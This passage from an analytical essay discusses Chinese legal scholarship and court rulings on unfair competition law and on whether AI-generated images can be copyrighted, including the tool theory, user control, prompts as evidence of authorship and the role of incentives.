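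There are also good arguments for the opposing view. Jiang describes a widely supported school that treats unfair competition law as a supplement to the intellectual-property statutes. One of its writers, Zheng Chengsi, compared those statutes to icebergs and unfair competition law to the sea they float in. The general clause is legislation too, so a judge who applies it is arguably doing what the legislature asked. Legislators also cannot have decided to leave a product free to copy if nobody had thought of it when they wrote the statute. If a rival can copy such a product at once, the firm that paid to develop it may never recover its costs, and other firms will be slower to invest.

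Li's strict approach might even increase the use of the general clause. When Blizzard sued over a copied card game, a Shanghai court treated more than 300 cards and their combinations as rules of play, which copyright does not protect. Another court denied copyright in footage of a video-game match, because matches are random and unrepeatable. Jiang observes that neither court objected to protection under a catch-all provision, and suspects that the statutory principle is partly responsible, because it encourages judges to read copyright narrowly, which leads claimants to look for protection elsewhere. Under the general clause, a defendant may also be unable to rely on copyright's exceptions.

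This seems the most serious objection to Li's position, because it concerns what judges do when they follow only half of it. Li could reply that they should read copyright narrowly and then dismiss the case, but a judge who thinks the copying was shabby will be reluctant to dismiss it while the general clause is available. The legislature has kept that clause, and its revised wording leaves judges about as much room as before. The text in force since 15 October 2025, set out in Wei (2025), *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, still requires businesses to follow good faith and business ethics, and now also requires them to take part fairly in market competition.

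Liu proposes protecting a firm only in its main market, where it earns most of its income. The model is an American case in which Motorola sent live basketball scores to pagers without the league's permission, and the court found that this did not compete directly with the league's main business of selling tickets and broadcasts. The test would still protect some things that copyright leaves free, so it goes further than Li's article appears to allow. But it would give a judge a reason to reject a claim even after finding that the defendant had copied.

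Liu also discusses a Beijing case about a report that a law firm had produced with software. The court held that the report was not a work because no natural person had created it, but added that the public was still not free to use it. The court reasoned that such reports would not circulate unless the investor had some protection. Under Li's 2006 rule, the finding that the report was not a work should normally have left anyone free to copy it.

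## Why Li holds that AI-generated content can be copyrighted

Li argued in two articles published in 2024 that the output of generative AI is a human achievement and can be a work, unlike the Beijing court that denied copyright in the software's report. The first, *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准* ("The standard for copyright in AI-generated content"; Li and Tu, 2024), appeared in the journal 知识产权 (Intellectual Property). The journal record gives Sun Yat-sen University's law school as the affiliation, which may be Tu's alone, since Li was at CUPL by then. The second, written with Xing, appeared later that year in 中国版权 (China Copyright) and deals more with how courts should decide disputes.

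A finished picture used to be hard to make, but a model can now produce one in seconds. Li and Tu argue that the thought put into revising prompts is now scarce instead, so copyright's incentive now applies to that thought. Taken alone, this resembles the argument from labour that Li had rejected in 2006, so much depends on whether prompting is creation or only effort.

### AI as a tool

Li and Xing argue that generating content with AI is creation, because AI is a tool of the person using it. Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin had already called this tool theory the mainstream view in *生成式 AI的作品认定与版权归属* ("Generative AI: recognising works and assigning copyright", 2023), and noted that courts had adopted it.

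The main legal obstacle is a regulation under the Copyright Law that defines creation as intellectual activity that directly produces a work. Organising, advising or supplying materials for someone else's creation does not count. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* ("Copyright in AI-generated content and its conflict with the production of knowledge"), describes two versions of the objection. Wang Qian holds that users influence the output only indirectly and cannot determine what it contains. Li Chen holds that a user who types instructions for a picture has not used the language of pictures, such as line and colour, and so has not expressed anything.

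Li and Tu reply that if the user is only an assistant, the only other possible creator is the AI, which would then need legal personality. This answers a critic who accepts that the picture is a work and denies only that the user made it, but not one who says that there is no work at all. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("How copyright law fulfils its function in the age of AI"), mention the macaque that grabbed a photographer's camera and took its own portrait, producing a photograph with no author.

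Li's CUPL colleague Feng Xiaoqing rejected the tool theory but still favoured copyright. Feng and Li Ke (2024) argued in *人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定位* ("The place of AI-generated content in copyright law") that the AI itself produces part of the expression, alongside the user's original contribution. Their paper appeared in the same journal as Li and Xing's, two issues earlier. They wanted courts to stop treating AI as a mere tool and look at each case flexibly. Their description of how the content is made is probably more accurate than the tool theory, but it raises the question of how much of the picture the user should own.

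In *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* ("Returning to the logic of copyright law in view of general AI"), Ding Wenjie (2023) argued that the law need not give anyone a further incentive if the AI made the main contribution to the original expression and existing incentives were enough to keep such content coming. Jiang Ge (2024) took the opposite view in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性* ("On whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted"), arguing that the history of photography shows that a large contribution from a machine need not stop the user from being an author. According to Wan and Li Yalan, Jiang would measure the human contribution by itself and not as a share of the whole. This approach seems a better defence of Li's conclusion than the claim that a model is just like a brush.

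The tool theory also raises a problem about liability. If the user is the author, the user should presumably be liable for a picture that copies someone else's. Yet the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI provider directly liable for infringing images of the character Ultraman generated from users' prompts. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* ("Copyright in generative AI output and the theory that conception decides"), worries that users could end up with the rights while providers bear the liability. Unlike a camera maker, which has no part in the photographs its customers take, an AI provider runs the model each time someone enters a prompt.

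### Randomness and control

The same prompt can produce a different picture each time. Wen Tianji (2024) argues in *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* ("Against the theory of AI as a creative tool") that this is enough to refute the tool theory, because neither the designers nor the users of current systems can predict the specific expression they will produce.

Li and Xing deny that randomness rules out copyright. Li and Tu had argued that it does not, because no author has absolute control over every part of a work. They distinguish an author's categorical intention, roughly the intention to make a certain kind of thing, from the semantic intention about what the work conveys. A watercolour painter may intend to paint a storm without deciding where each grain of pigment will settle, and nobody doubts that the painter is the author.

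Wan and Li Yalan reply that influencing a result is different from deciding it. Someone who directs an obedient assistant stroke by stroke can be the sole author of a painting, because the assistant adds nothing. But however long the prompt is, a model still determines part of the result. They also cite *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which an American court denied copyright in a wildflower garden because the plants' colours, scents and shapes came from nature.

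In their view, entering prompts repeatedly does not make the user an author either. Jason Allen entered prompts at least 624 times in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and the United States Copyright Office still refused to register the picture. Wan and Li Yalan compare such a user to someone who keeps picking up leaves and dropping them, but has not made a leaf.

The comparison is too harsh, because a user can look at a picture, see what went wrong and change the instruction, whereas dropping one leaf has no effect on the next. Zhang quotes a Midjourney user who at first needed 80 to 100 rounds to get a satisfactory image, and after much practice needed 30 to 50, sometimes fewer than 20. Practice would not help if the results were pure luck. But this is evidence of skill in giving instructions, which may not be authorship. Li Chen points out that restaurants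 now have professionals who choose and arrange dishes for a meal, and nobody thinks they cooked it. Li Yang is probably right that some randomness is compatible with copyright, but that doesn't show that a particular user had enough control.

### The comparison with photographs

According to Li and Xing, the originality of AI-generated content comes from the way the user selects and arranges prompts. They argue that a court should nevertheless judge originality as it would for a photograph, by looking only at the final expression, though the prompts can serve as supporting evidence.

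Zhang tested this comparison against the 1884 case that secured copyright for photographers in the United States, in which the Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. By the time he used the camera, his idea already had a visible form, which the camera recorded mechanically. A prompt is only a description in words, and the model turns it into lines and colours that the user never specified. Zhang concludes that the comparison fails both for the idea and for how the machine carries it out.

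A judge can see what Sarony arranged by looking at the portrait, because the camera did not rearrange it. An AI-generated image doesn't show which details the user asked for and which the model supplied. This matters for Li and Xing's test because, if originality comes from the prompts, it is hard to see how the image alone can prove it.

Wan and Li Yalan (2025), in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法* ("How to judge originality in copyright law"), argue that originality must link a particular person to a work, so a court must look at how the work was made. Li and Tu had rejected this "process theory" because it makes copyright depend on the method someone uses. Li and Tu have a point, since a novelist who dictates should have the same rights as one who types. But copyright already depends on process in one respect, because two people can each own copyright in very similar works if neither copied the other,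 and a court cannot tell from the works alone whether either person copied.

Zhang opposed copyright in AI output in 2023 but later changed position, partly because there were by then enough cases to show what users contribute. In a 2025 article, Zhang accepts copyright on three conditions. The user must describe the key elements of expression in the prompts, exercise reasonable control so that those elements appear in the result, and keep a record of the process. A single prompt, even a detailed one, would not be convincing evidence of control.

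Zhang and Li would therefore probably agree about most pictures that took many documented rounds. They would more likely disagree about a striking picture whose maker had lost the prompts. Under Li and Xing's test the picture could still qualify, but under Zhang's the claimant would lose for lack of proof.

### What prompts prove in a dispute

Originality usually comes up when someone sues for infringement. The claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Li and Xing hold that the role of prompts depends on whether the defendant used traditional tools or AI.

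A designer uses an image generator to make a poster of a heron riding a red bicycle through a flooded street. Through 40 rounds of prompts, she decides on a low viewpoint, a string of paper lanterns and their reflections in the water. The model adds brickwork and a crooked drainpipe that she never mentioned. A café then puts up a very similar poster.

If the café's owner painted that poster by hand, only the designer has prompts. They help to show that she is the author and that she chose the heron, viewpoint and lanterns. But if the owner had copied only the brickwork and the drainpipe, the prompts could hurt the designer's case by showing that she chose neither, and Zhang would not extend her copyright to those elements.

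If the café also used AI, its prompts matter as well. Two people using the same model might get similar pictures from similar ideas, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of copying. The café's log might show that it came up with a heron on a bicycle independently before the designer published hers, or that the owner had uploaded the designer's poster and asked for a slightly different version.

The court might end up protecting the prompt instead of the picture. Zhang quotes the American scholar Mark Lemley, who wondered whether copying an original prompt would infringe while using a different prompt to get nearly the same picture would not. Zhang's method doesn't fully avoid this risk. Ordinary viewers would first compare the pictures. If these were similar but not identical, people experienced in prompting would compare the prompts, so the café might avoid liability by describing the designer's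 poster in different words. Li and Xing's focus on the final expression handles this better, because the poster is what the café wanted to copy.

A court in Zhangjiagang decided a real dispute of this kind, over pictures of an artistic chair. The claimant had made the pictures with Midjourney and posted approximate prompts online, and the defendant had consulted them. The court accepted that AI output could be copyrighted, and compared the prompts before comparing the pictures. But the claimant could not produce the actual prompts or a record of the process, and lost.

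### The Chinese rulings

The leading decision in favour of users came before both of Li's 2024 articles. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion. 陳 (2024) dates the ruling to 27 November 2023 in *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題* ("AI and its output in copyright law, seen through mainland China's first such case"). According to Zhang, the man entered positive prompts, such as "Japanese idol" and "cool pose", and negative prompts to exclude unwanted features, such as "painting" and "cartoon". He changed the prompts three times before choosing the final image.

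The court accepted that the claimant had not told the model exactly how to draw each line or colour. It found enough choice and arrangement in his prompts for the figure and his settings for the layout, and compared the generator to a smartphone camera. Li and Xing's later reasoning is similar, but the court looked at the whole process from the first idea to the final selection. The claimant asked for 5,000 yuan and, Cao reports, received 500.

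Courts in Changshu and Wuhan also ruled for users. In the Wuhan case, the claimant produced the prompts and settings, and the court found that they corresponded to elements and effects in the picture. This correspondence is fairly good evidence of control because it connects particular instructions with particular results.

Courts have since become stricter about proof. Binxin Li, Sally Wang and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, report that in September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim because the claimant had not provided complete generation records. They add that a claimant who cannot get the same output from the same prompts also has a weaker case. The demand for records is reasonable, but rerunning the prompts is a poor test and weaker evidence than a log from the time of creation. As Zhang notes, models change and may give a different picture even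 when the user did everything the first time.

In November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai considered whether prompts themselves could be copyrighted. It held that an unstructured list of picture elements, artistic styles and forms of presentation was only an idea. According to Cao, the court also feared that protecting such prompts would turn too much ordinary language into private property and hold back innovation with AI.

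This casts doubt on Li and Xing's claim about where originality comes from, though it doesn't directly contradict their defence of rights in the output. If a list of prompts contains only ideas, choosing what goes on the list may contribute only ideas to the picture. They could answer with Zhang's example of a photographer who asks a sitter for a playful look. The request is not a spoken work, but it still helps to shape the portrait.

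### Incentives, overlapping rights and artists

Even if a user's picture fits the legal definition of a work, copyright in it may do more harm than good. Wan and Li Yalan (2026) argue that copyright law should avoid hindering creation but has no duty to motivate it. AI users already get pictures without learning to draw or paying an illustrator. American law has not protected output generated from prompts alone, and this does not seem to have seriously held back the American AI industry. For now, Wan and Li Yalan would rely on unfair competition law for output with commercial value.

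Li gave legislators similar advice in 2006. But copyright covers private letters and wedding photographs, which people would produce anyway, and courts do not ask whether the writer of a particular letter needed encouragement. The lack of an incentive effect is therefore a better reason to change the statute than to find that a picture is not a work.

Li and Xing also consider whether copyright in AI output would lead to a tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can forbid the use of something that hardly anyone can use it. They think it would not. Li and Tu had argued that rights over such output would be very narrow, so even a minimal standard of originality, far below the "height of creation" that Li wanted in 2006, would not produce a flood of rights. Jiang adds that people remain free to create similar things independently and that courts can adjust the remedies.

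Cao still expects a flood of copyrighted works, because copyright arises automatically and models produce content extremely fast. The cost of obtaining permissions would rise with the number of works. Platforms could also use their terms of service to collect the rights in everything their users generate. Zhang describes a user who makes thousands of images from simple prompts, spreads them online and sues whoever reuses them. Narrow rights would not stop this, because even the narrowest copyright covers exact copying. Winning 500 yuan from each of 50 copiers would bring in 25,000 yuan before costs. The courts' demand for records is a more promising safeguard, since someone who generates pictures in bulk would have trouble proving control over each one.

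The other worry is that AI will leave human artists too little room. Li and Xing reply that AI-generated content lacks authenticity (真实性) and so cannot threaten human works in the long term. This is plausible for a painting that people value because of the artist's life. Wan and Li Yalan themselves say that Jackson Pollock's way of working was part of what made his paintings matter. Pollock's reputation survived when, two years after his death, the artist Jean Tinguely exhibited machines that produced about 40,000 abstract pictures.

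It is much less plausible for advertising, packaging and stock illustration, where buyers may not care who made a picture. In the Changshu case, a property developer used the claimant's AI-generated image without permission, and well-known companies were already asking the claimant for advertising designs. Refusing copyright might not help illustrators, who would then compete with pictures that anyone could copy for free, but it would give companies that want exclusive rights in their advertising a reason to hire them.
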